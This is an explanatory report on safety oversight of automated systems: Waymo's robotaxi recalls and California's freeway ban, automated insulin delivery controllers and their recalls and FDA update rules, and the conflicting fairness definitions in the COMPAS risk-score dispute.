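The Austin school district counted 19 violations in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in the first months of the school year. In one, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations. Nobody was hurt. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, but the company refused, according to the district's police chief.

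Waymo had finished updating its fleet by 17 November 2025 and claimed that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. In FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the police chief described a video from 1 December in which a Waymo car passed a bus while students were boarding. The bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute.

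In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to investigate whether the fix had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator did so because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, later changes may have fixed what the November 2025 update did not. But a car is cited only if somebody notices and reports it, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations would be.

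### Flooded roads and freeway construction

The next recall, 26E026, covered 3,791 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it couldn't safely cross. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather. Again, the car had apparently detected the hazard well enough but responded to it wrongly.

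Waymo had no finished remedy when it filed in May. As an interim measure, it had tightened the limits on the weather the cars could operate in and changed their maps. All the cars had these limits by 20 April, according to NHTSA. These measures seem not to have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

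Recall 26E035, filed in June 2026, covered 3,871 cars that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 incidents from Waymo's account: one in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp closure signs, and those in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a lane.

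In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first sounds like a fault in planning and the second like one in perception, and they would need different repairs. A car might swerve between cones because its software ranked fast traffic as the greater danger, or because it classified the cones as clutter and detected no danger there.

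The problem had already returned once before the recall. According to the filing's chronology, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, Waymo's safety committee first restricted freeway driving until engineers had improved the cars' response to closures. After the seven incidents of 18 May, the committee met the next day to impose new restrictions. Waymo began installing a software remedy on 16 June and put the cars back on freeways on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). By October, its cars were driving in closed lanes again.

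### Closed lanes and a police officer's signal

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 cars in its fleet. The first, 26E086, concerned closed freeway lanes. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which led to a collision or injury. Waymo has kept its robotaxi service off freeways while it works on a remedy.

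The second recall, 26E087, followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* recounts the collision from Waymo's filing. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

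A human driver would remember the instruction while the officer was out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe also failed to use information it had received and needed, because it discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassified her. Engineers can address this with an explicit rule, such as one that keeps a police order to stop in force until an officer cancels it, but the car still has to recognise the signals.

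Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. The accounts of the filing mention no temporary limit in between. They also mention no repeat since the update, but two weeks is too short to tell whether it worked.

### California's freeway ban

By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had suspended Cruise's permit in 2023, had stopped waiting for a software fix. On 11 November 2026 it changed Waymo's permit to bar the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that a DMV spokesman named two incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, a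 Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV noted that similar incursions had occurred in May and that Waymo had since taken corrective action.

Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, though it continues to test there with trained staff behind the wheel. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can return to California's freeways.

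The ban narrows the cars' operational design domain. This is a blunt form of control, but unlike retraining a model, it doesn't require anyone to know why the cars enter closed lanes or to predict what new software will do. Waymo can keep the cars out of closed freeway lanes by removing freeways from the map they use for routing, and officials can easily check compliance. Formal distance rules, which a later section covers, limit how a car moves on a road rather than which roads it can use.

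Such a limit only works where somebody can identify the hazard in advance. This is easy for freeways, which are on every map. Floods are harder, because a forecast covers a whole city and the water collects in one dip in the road. A police officer may start directing traffic at any intersection without notice. School buses run at known hours, so Austin was effectively asking for a narrower domain. This would have prevented most of the violations, but Waymo would have lost its morning and afternoon business.

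Banning Waymo from freeways doesn't fix the fault in its software, and construction crews also close lanes on the city streets where it still operates. The ban moves some trips onto streets with more pedestrians and intersections, and the DMV hasn't published an estimate of the net effect on injuries. The ban makes it slower to collect the evidence that would justify lifting it. Waymo had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. To show with 95 percent confidence that new software had cut that rate to a tenth, it would need about 110 days without an incident while doing the same amount of freeway driving per day. Waymo could gather some of that evidence in simulation or with test drivers, but then it would have to show that the tests resemble ordinary service.

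### How a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with the DMV's finding of an imminent hazard. The crash statistics leave out freeways, and none of the freeway incidents caused a collision, so the statistics don't reflect them. At its recent pace, Waymo drove about 22 million miles in the 40 days that contained the 11 incidents, or one incident for every 2 million miles. If one closed-lane incident in 100 seriously injured a road worker (an invented figure, to show the scale), and these crashes were counted, the fault would add 0.005 serious crashes per million miles to a rate of about 0.011. Waymo's advantage over human drivers would shrink from 95 percent to between 92 and 93 percent, so the fleet could keep injuring road workers and still have a much lower average rate of serious crashes than human drivers.

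A low average crash rate mostly benefits people other than those endangered by a particular fault. A road crew working behind a line of cones, for example, gets little benefit from fewer crashes at intersections. High mileage makes the average more reliable, but it also gives a rare fault more chances to occur. In 2025, NHTSA concluded from Waymo's mileage that other incidents involving school buses had probably gone unreported.

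The incidents also cluster, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on each of two days in November. Every Waymo car with the same software is likely to misread the same row of cones in the same way, whereas human drivers make mistakes separately. The usual confidence intervals for crash rates assume that events are independent, which is reasonable for most collisions but understates the uncertainty about a fault that the whole fleet shares. Shared software also means that a successful fix reaches every car within days, which no training campaign for human drivers could do.

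Waymo presents recalls as a normal part of improving its cars. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson described the two November filings as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had called the school-bus recall part of its "commitment to continuous improvement" in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). This view has considerable merit. A recall puts the defect on public record in the company's own words, and the number of recalls partly reflects how closely Waymo and its regulators watch the cars. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

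But the argument depends on the fixes working, and the two faults with the longest history both returned after Waymo declared a remedy. If the repair is retraining a model on examples of construction zones, engineers can check it only by testing, and passing tests on the layouts from April and May is limited evidence that the car will handle a new layout in November. In its descriptions of the defects, Waymo hasn't disclosed how much of the faulty behaviour was learned, so outsiders can't tell how far this problem explains the failures.

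Recalls are a late means of control because someone first has to see a car behave wrongly. A television station and a school district, rather than Waymo, made the school bus problem public. After a recall, NHTSA finds out whether the remedy worked mostly by waiting for further incidents. It opened its query about the school buses almost a year after the update that was meant to fix the problem.

### Tesla's missing mileage

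Much less is known about Tesla's driverless service. The Los Angeles Times reports that Tesla, like Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, claims its cars are safer than human drivers. It also reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi one day after its launch in Austin, which is too early to reveal much about how often the cars crash.

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far their cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and the other companies do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. Until Tesla publishes such figures, outsiders can't check its safety claim the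 way they can check Waymo's.

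## Automated insulin delivery: bounding a controller that doses a patient

A driverless car that can't handle a situation can usually stop, which in most places makes everyone safer, but an insulin pump has no equivalent safe option. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells, so they must take it for life. Too much can kill them within hours, and going without it can kill them within days. Many now wear a device that sets part of the dose automatically. Manufacturers limit the harm it can do mainly with hand-written rules, and the dosing software they sell has learned very little from data. Researchers are now testing controllers that learn more.

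### The loop and its delays

An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor, a controller and a pump. The sensor sits just under the skin and sends a reading every few minutes. The controller, a program that runs on the pump or a phone, calculates how much insulin to give, and the pump delivers it under the skin through a thin tube. Later readings reflect the effects of earlier doses, which is why engineers call the system a closed loop. The controllers described in *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, a 2023 review, adjust delivery every 5 to 10 minutes.

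Most systems on sale are hybrids. The controller varies the background supply, called basal insulin, and may add correction doses. But the user still counts the carbohydrate in each meal and enters it, and the pump then gives a larger dose called a bolus.

Doctors generally want glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). *Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes* cites treatment goals of more than 70 percent of the time in that range and less than 4 percent below it. Glucose just under 70 causes shaking and sweating, while much lower levels cause confusion, seizures and sometimes death. High glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, mostly over years. But without any insulin, the body burns fat instead of glucose and builds up acids called ketones. The resulting emergency, diabetic ketoacidosis, can begin within hours of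 a pump failure because pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin, so the body has no reserve.

Stopping the pump is therefore right when glucose is falling towards 70, but dangerous if the pump stays off all night with glucose at 250. The usual fallback is to keep dosing in a simpler way. When Tandem Diabetes Care, an American pump maker, recalled 85 pumps over a fault in its Control-IQ+ controller, it told users to switch the controller off and let the pump deliver their pre-programmed rates, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the pump itself fails, someone has to inject the insulin with a syringe, so users have to carry supplies.

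Delays make the controller's task harder. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, where the level lags several minutes behind that in the blood. Rapid-acting insulin starts working after about 15 minutes, peaks after an hour or more, and lasts for several hours. A meal can raise glucose much faster than the insulin acts. Delivered insulin cannot be removed, so the usual remedy for an overdose is sugar.

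### What commercial controllers are

The 2023 review describes three types of controller. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller sets the dose from how far glucose is from its target, how much that gap has accumulated over time, and how fast it is changing. A fuzzy-logic controller applies rules that imitate the reasoning of experienced clinicians. A model-predictive controller forecasts glucose with equations for how the body absorbs and uses insulin, then searches for the doses that give the best forecast. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, a 2018 review, explains that researchers came to prefer the model-predictive type because a PID controller only reacts to changes, while a forecast can partly make up for the delays.

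In a typical model-predictive controller, the program chooses a series of doses for the next few hours to minimise

Σ (predicted glucose − target)² + λ Σ (dose − usual basal dose)²

with every dose between zero and a cap. The weight λ sets how strongly the calculation favours the usual dose. The pump delivers only the first dose in the series, and a few minutes later the program repeats the whole calculation with a new reading. The formula is an objective function, but the program minimises it afresh for each dose instead of once in training. The cap is a fixed limit rather than a penalty, so no predicted benefit can justify a dose above it.

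Commercial products use different controllers. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G has a PID controller, and Insulet's Omnipod 5 has a model-predictive one. Tandem's Control-IQ, which grew out of research at the University of Virginia, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and then applies fixed thresholds. It reduces basal insulin as the forecast falls, stops it when the forecast is below 70 mg/dL, and may add a correction when the forecast is above 180 mg/dL.

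Very little of an insulin controller is learned. Engineers choose the equations and thresholds, and clinicians enter each patient's starting settings. Some controllers then fit a few numbers to data from use, but these numbers have a known meaning and stay within limits that engineers wrote. Omnipod 5, for example, recalculates the user's typical daily insulin each time the user changes the pump. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) searched for randomized trials of insulin dosing with AI, excluding systems that only follow fixed rules. It found seven trials, and the five in type 1 diabetes all tested research systems.

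Controllers with so little learning already help patients. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* compared the MiniMed 670G and 770G with injections at 32 centres. Among people whose glucose had been too high, the automated systems lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the past few months, by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. People who started with better control spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL with the automated systems. Severe lows occurred at a rate of 1.82 per 100 patient-years on automated delivery, which is only about one event among 129 people over six months.

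### One dose, worked through

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL. The sensor reads 210 mg/dL and rising by 1 mg/dL a minute, and 1.25 units of an earlier bolus have yet to act. The controller in this example is a simplified Control-IQ. It forecasts glucose with a straight line, whereas the real one uses a model of the body, but it uses the target and limits in Tandem's user guide.

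1. In 30 minutes the line reaches 240, which is above 180, so a correction is due.
2. Bringing 240 down to the target of 110 means lowering glucose by 130, which takes 130 / 40 = 3.25 units.
3. Subtracting the 1.25 units still active leaves 2 units.
4. The controller gives 60 percent of that, or 1.2 units.
5. The dose is below the cap of 6 units, and the pump has given no other bolus in the past hour, so delivery goes ahead.

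Without the subtraction, the controller would give 1.95 units. If it also had no hourly limit, it would give about as much again at every five-minute reading, because the first dose would take so long to affect the readings. After six doses the person would have received nearly 12 units, enough to lower glucose by more than 460 when it started at 210.

The 60 percent rule helps when the sensor is wrong. Suppose it reads a steady 200 when the true value is 120, and no earlier insulin is active. The full correction of 2.25 units would take the person down to 30, a level that can cause a seizure. The reduced dose of 1.35 units would take them to 66, a mild low. If the sensor is still 80 points too high, it then reads 146 and triggers no further correction.

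The six-unit cap does nothing in this case, because six units would lower this person's glucose by 240. It protects someone whose glucose falls by 10 for each unit much better. A cap in units limits the dose regardless of the forecast, provided the pump's own software works. It does not limit glucose, which also depends on food, exercise, illness and the accuracy of the sensor.

Limits like these affect doses in practice. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial of PEPPER, a bolus calculator that adapts its advice from past meals. Safety limits constrained a median of 5 percent of its recommendations, and users could also reject the advice. In a trial of a similar calculator, ABC4D, people accepted 79 percent of its mealtime doses, compared with 94 percent from an ordinary calculator. Neither adaptive calculator significantly improved glucose control. For ABC4D, it is hard to tell whether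 the advice was no better or people didn't follow it enough to benefit.

### A network trained to copy a controller

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at UVA used a neural network for the whole dosing calculation. They ran their existing model-predictive controller on simulated patients for about 4.5 million simulated days, then trained the network to reproduce its doses. In the trial, 15 adults with type 1 diabetes spent 20 hours in a hotel on each controller, in random order. UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that participants' blood glucose was in the target range 86 percent of the time with the network and 87 percent with the original controller.

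Rodrigues and colleagues found that glucose was below 70 mg/dL 1.88 percent of the time with the network and 1.79 percent with the original controller, a difference of about one minute in a 20-hour session. They also ran both controllers in the background on identical inputs. The recommended insulin differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour in either direction, or about 3 percent for someone who needs one unit of basal insulin an hour.

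The network was built to be equivalent, so these results don't show that learning improves dosing. Its advantage was that it calculated a dose in 1.4 milliseconds instead of 8.3, which matters for a small chip in a pump. In the 2024 interview *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency*, Kovatchev said that the network did not learn from the patients in the study, although he hopes later versions will.

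A learned controller trained to copy an existing one is unusually easy to check, because the original supplies an answer to compare against for any input, which most learned systems lack. Engineers can therefore test millions of situations without risk to a patient. They can also keep a dose cap outside the network, as ordinary code. But the copy inherits any mistakes in the original, and even if the two controllers differ little on average, they may differ greatly in an unusual situation. Rodrigues and colleagues report that the researchers called for rigorous training procedures, supervision by a separate safety system, and regulatory oversight.

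The next version needed about 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for its predecessor, and was small enough to fit on existing pump hardware. In a retrospective comparison, 99 percent of its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and there were no differences when glucose was below 70. If the controller doses every five minutes, the remaining 1 percent is about three doses a day, and how much those doses differ matters more than the average difference.

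In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults used this version for a week and their usual system for another week. Mean glucose was 161 mg/dL with the network and 168 mg/dL with the usual system. Participants spent 1.6 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL with the network, or about 23 minutes a day, compared with 0.9 percent, or about 13 minutes, with their usual system. Both figures are well under the 4 percent limit, and six people are too few to show whether the increase was real.

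### Dosing for meals nobody announces

The UVA system, AIDANET, can also run fully automatically, without users entering their meals. This is harder than copying a hybrid controller, because the controller has to infer a meal from its effect on glucose, and by then the insulin is already late. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a different system, which uses a neural network to detect meals. It detected 83.3 percent of them, after 25.9 minutes on average, and 16.6 percent of its detections were false. For every 100 meals, that means about 17 missed meals and about 17 false detections. Each false detection can lead to a dose of insulin for food the person hasn't eaten.

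The main home trial of full automation is FCL@Home, published as *Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-four people aged 14 and over completed it. They used AIDANET for five days in a supervised hotel and then seven days at home, and the researchers recorded two weeks of their usual care for comparison. *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, a conference abstract by Forlenza, Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues, reports that mean glucose fell from 177.9 to 163.8 mg/dL. Time below 70 mg/dL was no worse than in usual care by the trial's statistical test. Participants went from four mealtime boluses a day to none.

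*Can insulin delivery be fully automated?*, a summary by the Canadian research group Type 1 BETTER, reports that most of the improvement came at night. People with the highest glucose at the start gained the most, about 13 percentage points more time in range, compared with an average of 6. The summary also describes usual care as either a hybrid system or a pump without automation. If so, the gain over hybrid systems alone may be smaller than the abstract's title suggests.

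Exercise was the clearest weakness. It can lower glucose quickly, and a controller can't remove insulin it has already given. In 82 exercise sessions at the hotel, participants had 16 lows that interrupted the workout and needed sugar, about one for every five sessions, although glucose never fell below 54. The trial has no matching figure for usual care, so it can't show whether full automation made exercise riskier. Some participants also reported less control and flexibility in their daily lives.

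The trial's conditions were less risky than ordinary use. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Fully Closed Loop At Home (FCL@Home)*, participants were monitored remotely during the week at home and had to live with someone who knew how to handle a severe low. The researchers excluded anyone who, in the past year, had had ketoacidosis or a severe low with a seizure or loss of consciousness, so many of the people most likely to come to harm were absent.

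Thirty-four people over 12 days adds up to about 1.1 patient-years. By the same calculation as for road deaths, researchers would need about 165 patient-years without a severe low to show at 95 percent confidence that severe lows were no more common than the 1.82 per 100 patient-years in the MiniMed trial.

No company has yet taken a fully automated system of this kind through the FDA's usual clearance process. Insulet plans to apply in 2027, and MedTech Dive describes a close race with MiniMed and Tandem.

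### Learning a dose by trial and error

Reinforcement learning has no reference answer like the one that made the UVA copy easy to check. A program tries doses, usually on simulated patients, and scores the results with a numerical reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule that maps readings to doses, to raise the score. Developers have to decide how much worse a low is than a high, and the simulator has to resemble real people. Thomas and colleagues' simulated diabetes experiment, discussed in the section on Seldonian algorithms, shows that a learner can make lows more common even when the reward penalizes them. In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Zhao, Chaw and colleagues name safety and training efficiency as obstacles to clinical use.

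The UVA group has used the method for a narrower task. Its "bolus priming" feature adds mealtime insulin doses to AIDANET, so the learned policy works alongside an existing controller instead of replacing it. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) describes a trial with 16 adults, who would use ordinary AIDANET at home for a week, then both versions for 18 hours each under supervision, then the new version at home for a week. Only the order of the supervised sessions is random. The new version always comes last in the home weeks, so the effect of growing familiarity with the equipment could be mistaken for an effect of the learned doses.

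The trial was due to end in July 2025. TrialX's copy of the registry entry, *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, still lists it as recruiting, but may be out of date, as registry entries often are. Rodrigues and colleagues include no results from the trial, but their review also omits FCL@Home, so this isn't strong evidence that none exist. UVA is recruiting adults for a follow-on study of about nine weeks, according to UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*.

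An earlier trial, reported in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested the method in 16 people with type 2 diabetes. Their average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), with no severe lows. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have come from closer attention to treatment.

### Where the recorded harm came from

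Most reported injuries from insulin devices have causes other than learned dosing. The largest count is for the Tandem Mobi, a small pump that can falsely detect a blockage in the flow of insulin. It then sounds an alarm and stops delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that Tandem had linked 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths to the problem by 28 October 2026. The company is withdrawing certain pumps and has issued new instructions for the rest. The withdrawal suggests a hardware fault, but the alarm also depends on software that interprets the pump's measurements.

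Pumps stop when they detect a blockage because pushing against a real one builds up pressure, and the patient may get a sudden dose when the tube clears. A missed blockage also leaves the patient without insulin, so the alarm threshold trades one danger against another. Conformal methods, covered in a later section, can calibrate such alarms to a chosen error rate.

Another Mobi fault was an ordinary software error. The pump's software checks the current through a small motor that vibrates to alert the user. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* explains that the software could wrongly detect a failure in this motor, then stop insulin delivery and cut the connection to the sensor. The recall covered more than 17,700 pumps, according to Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction*, and Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 2025.

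A phone app caused more harm than that without changing the dose calculation. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* describes a version of Tandem's iPhone app that repeatedly crashed and restarted. The extra Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery until it shut down. According to the FDA, some users still had drained batteries after installing the first fix, and Tandem released another version in August 2024.

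Insulet's Omnipod fault was in the hardware. Some of its disposable pumps, called Pods, had a small tear in the tubing just above the skin, which let insulin leak out. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* puts the number of Pods at around 7 million, with 24 reports of serious adverse events and no deaths. The controller counts the leaked insulin as delivered and subtracts it from later corrections, so it may give too little just when the patient needs more.

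Sensor errors affect the dose even when the pump and controller work perfectly. In November 2025 Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read falsely low for long periods. About 3 million of the affected sensors had gone to the United States. Abbott reported that the fault might be linked to 736 serious adverse events worldwide and to seven deaths, all of which occurred outside the United States. Many people with these sensors dose by hand, so the count doesn't measure harm from automated delivery. But a controller given a false reading of 60 mg/dL will stop insulin, and a dose cap offers no protection because the patient is getting too little insulin, not too much.

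Two other Tandem faults were in the dosing software. One affected how Control-IQ+ filled gaps in the sensor data. If the connection dropped and glucose was above 255 at either end of the gap, the software calculated the wrong trend and could give too much or too little insulin, according to itsrecalled, a site that republishes FDA data. The other could trigger an unexpected automatic correction in pumps paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*. Both affected version 7.9 software, the same series as the update Tandem used to repair the false motor failures. Engineers can find such a fault in the code, write a test that reproduces it, and confirm that the corrected code passes, even though a strange dose with no visible cause looks like learned misbehaviour to the patient.

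None of these recalls was attributed to a learned dosing policy. That is little evidence of how safe such policies are, because hardly anyone uses one outside a trial. Readers also can't use the injury counts to rank the devices, because the counts depend on how many people use each product and how readily they report problems, and a report doesn't prove that the fault caused the injury.

### Approving updates in advance

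A manufacturer normally needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Regularly retraining a learned model would therefore mean repeated applications. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new application.

Under the agency's final guidance for AI devices, published in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a learned meal detector might plan to retrain it each year on data from new users. The protocol would state in advance where the data come from, how the company keeps test data separate from training data, and what the new version must achieve, such as detecting at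 least as many meals as before with no more false detections. The company could not release a version under the plan if it failed to meet these requirements.

Such a plan covers only the changes it describes, and those changes must keep the device within its intended use. Extending a controller from type 1 to type 2 diabetes would generally need a new application. Approving a model's updates also does not prevent torn tubing, a bad batch of sensors or a crashing phone app.

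The FDA's review also leaves a statistical gap, because it covers the test and not each model that later passes it. If the test passes 5 percent of harmful updates and a company tries ten of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 percent, assuming the results are independent. Small losses can also add up. If each version may spend half a percentage point more time below 70 than the one before, a controller that starts at 1.9 percent could exceed the 4 percent limit after five updates. A plan can prevent this by comparing every version with the original and using fresh test data each time.

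The guidance also allows for devices that adapt automatically to each user. This comes closest to what Kovatchev hopes for, and it is the hardest kind of update to check. A pump collects enough readings to show within weeks whether a person's average glucose has improved. But at the rate in the MiniMed trial, one person would have a severe low about once in 55 years, so their own record would take far too long to show whether the adaptation had made severe lows more likely.

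## COMPAS: when definitions of a fair risk score conflict

Doctors largely agree on what an insulin controller should achieve, and glucose readings show within hours whether it did, but people who judge criminal risk scores don't agree on what a score should achieve. Critics and defenders of COMPAS, a score that American courts use, have looked at much the same figures and disagreed about whether it is fair, because they measure fairness differently. Researchers have since proved that, outside unusual cases, no score can meet both definitions of fairness.

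### What goes into the score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) dates from the 1990s, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, and is owned by equivant, formerly Northpointe. It is far simpler than the models in a driverless car. It uses a statistical formula to compare facts about a defendant with data on other offenders, and produces separate scores for risks such as general reoffending and violent reoffending.

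The facts come from criminal records and an interview. The full questionnaire has 137 items, including how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs and whether a parent ever went to prison. Most of the items help officials plan treatment and do not affect the risk scores, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*. The company's guide, which Justice Ann Walsh Bradley cites in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), describes the risk scores as based largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors such as substance abuse.

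Each score runs from 1 to 10. The number is a rank within a comparison group, so a score of 7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of reoffending. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, and judges then saw the scores in the reports they read before sentencing. The company that makes COMPAS treats the formula as a trade secret. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that the company gave its journalists the basics, including that education and employment count, but withheld the calculations. Defendants can therefore check the answers entered about them but cannot recalculate their scores.

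### Broward County's numbers

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters matched names and birth dates to court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They treated medium and high scores alike as "higher risk". Their comparison of errors covered 7,214 people, most of them black or white:

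| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the score was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the ratio rose to about three.

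Northpointe cited the last row, which shows that a higher-risk label proved correct about 60 percent of the time for either group, so it meant roughly the same thing for both. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to the non-profit CRJ. They tested calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same rate of rearrest in every group. COMPAS meets this standard only approximately. ProPublica found that black defendants in each risk band were rearrested somewhat more often, the opposite of what one would expect if the score exaggerated their risk of arrest.

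The two sides used different denominators. ProPublica calculated the share of people not arrested again who had been labelled higher-risk, while Northpointe calculated the share of people labelled higher-risk who were arrested again. ProPublica's figure matters to a defendant who will commit no more crimes, but a judge looking at a label needs Northpointe's.

*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica applied its two-year cutoff inconsistently, which raised the overall reoffending rate in its data from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap in errors remains. But if those rates stay the same, the lower reoffending rate means that only about 52 percent of all people labelled higher-risk reoffended, compared with the 61 percent that ProPublica reported.

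### Why both sides can be right

Consider a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk, so the number of reoffenders with a high-risk label is pN × (1 − FNR). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high-risk labels that prove correct, so for each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong high-risk labels. The false positive rate (FPR) is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. N cancels, which leaves

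FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but reoffend at different rates, their false positive rates must differ. The identity follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any labels, whether a person or an algorithm assigns them.

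Suppose half of one group reoffends and 30 percent of another, with a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 35 percent in both:

| Per 1,000 people | Group with p = 50% | Group with p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 325 | 195 |
| All high-risk labels | 542 | 325 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 217 | 130 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

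The group with more reoffenders gets more high-risk labels, and so more wrong ones. Because this group also has fewer people who do not reoffend, a larger share of them are wrongly labelled high-risk.

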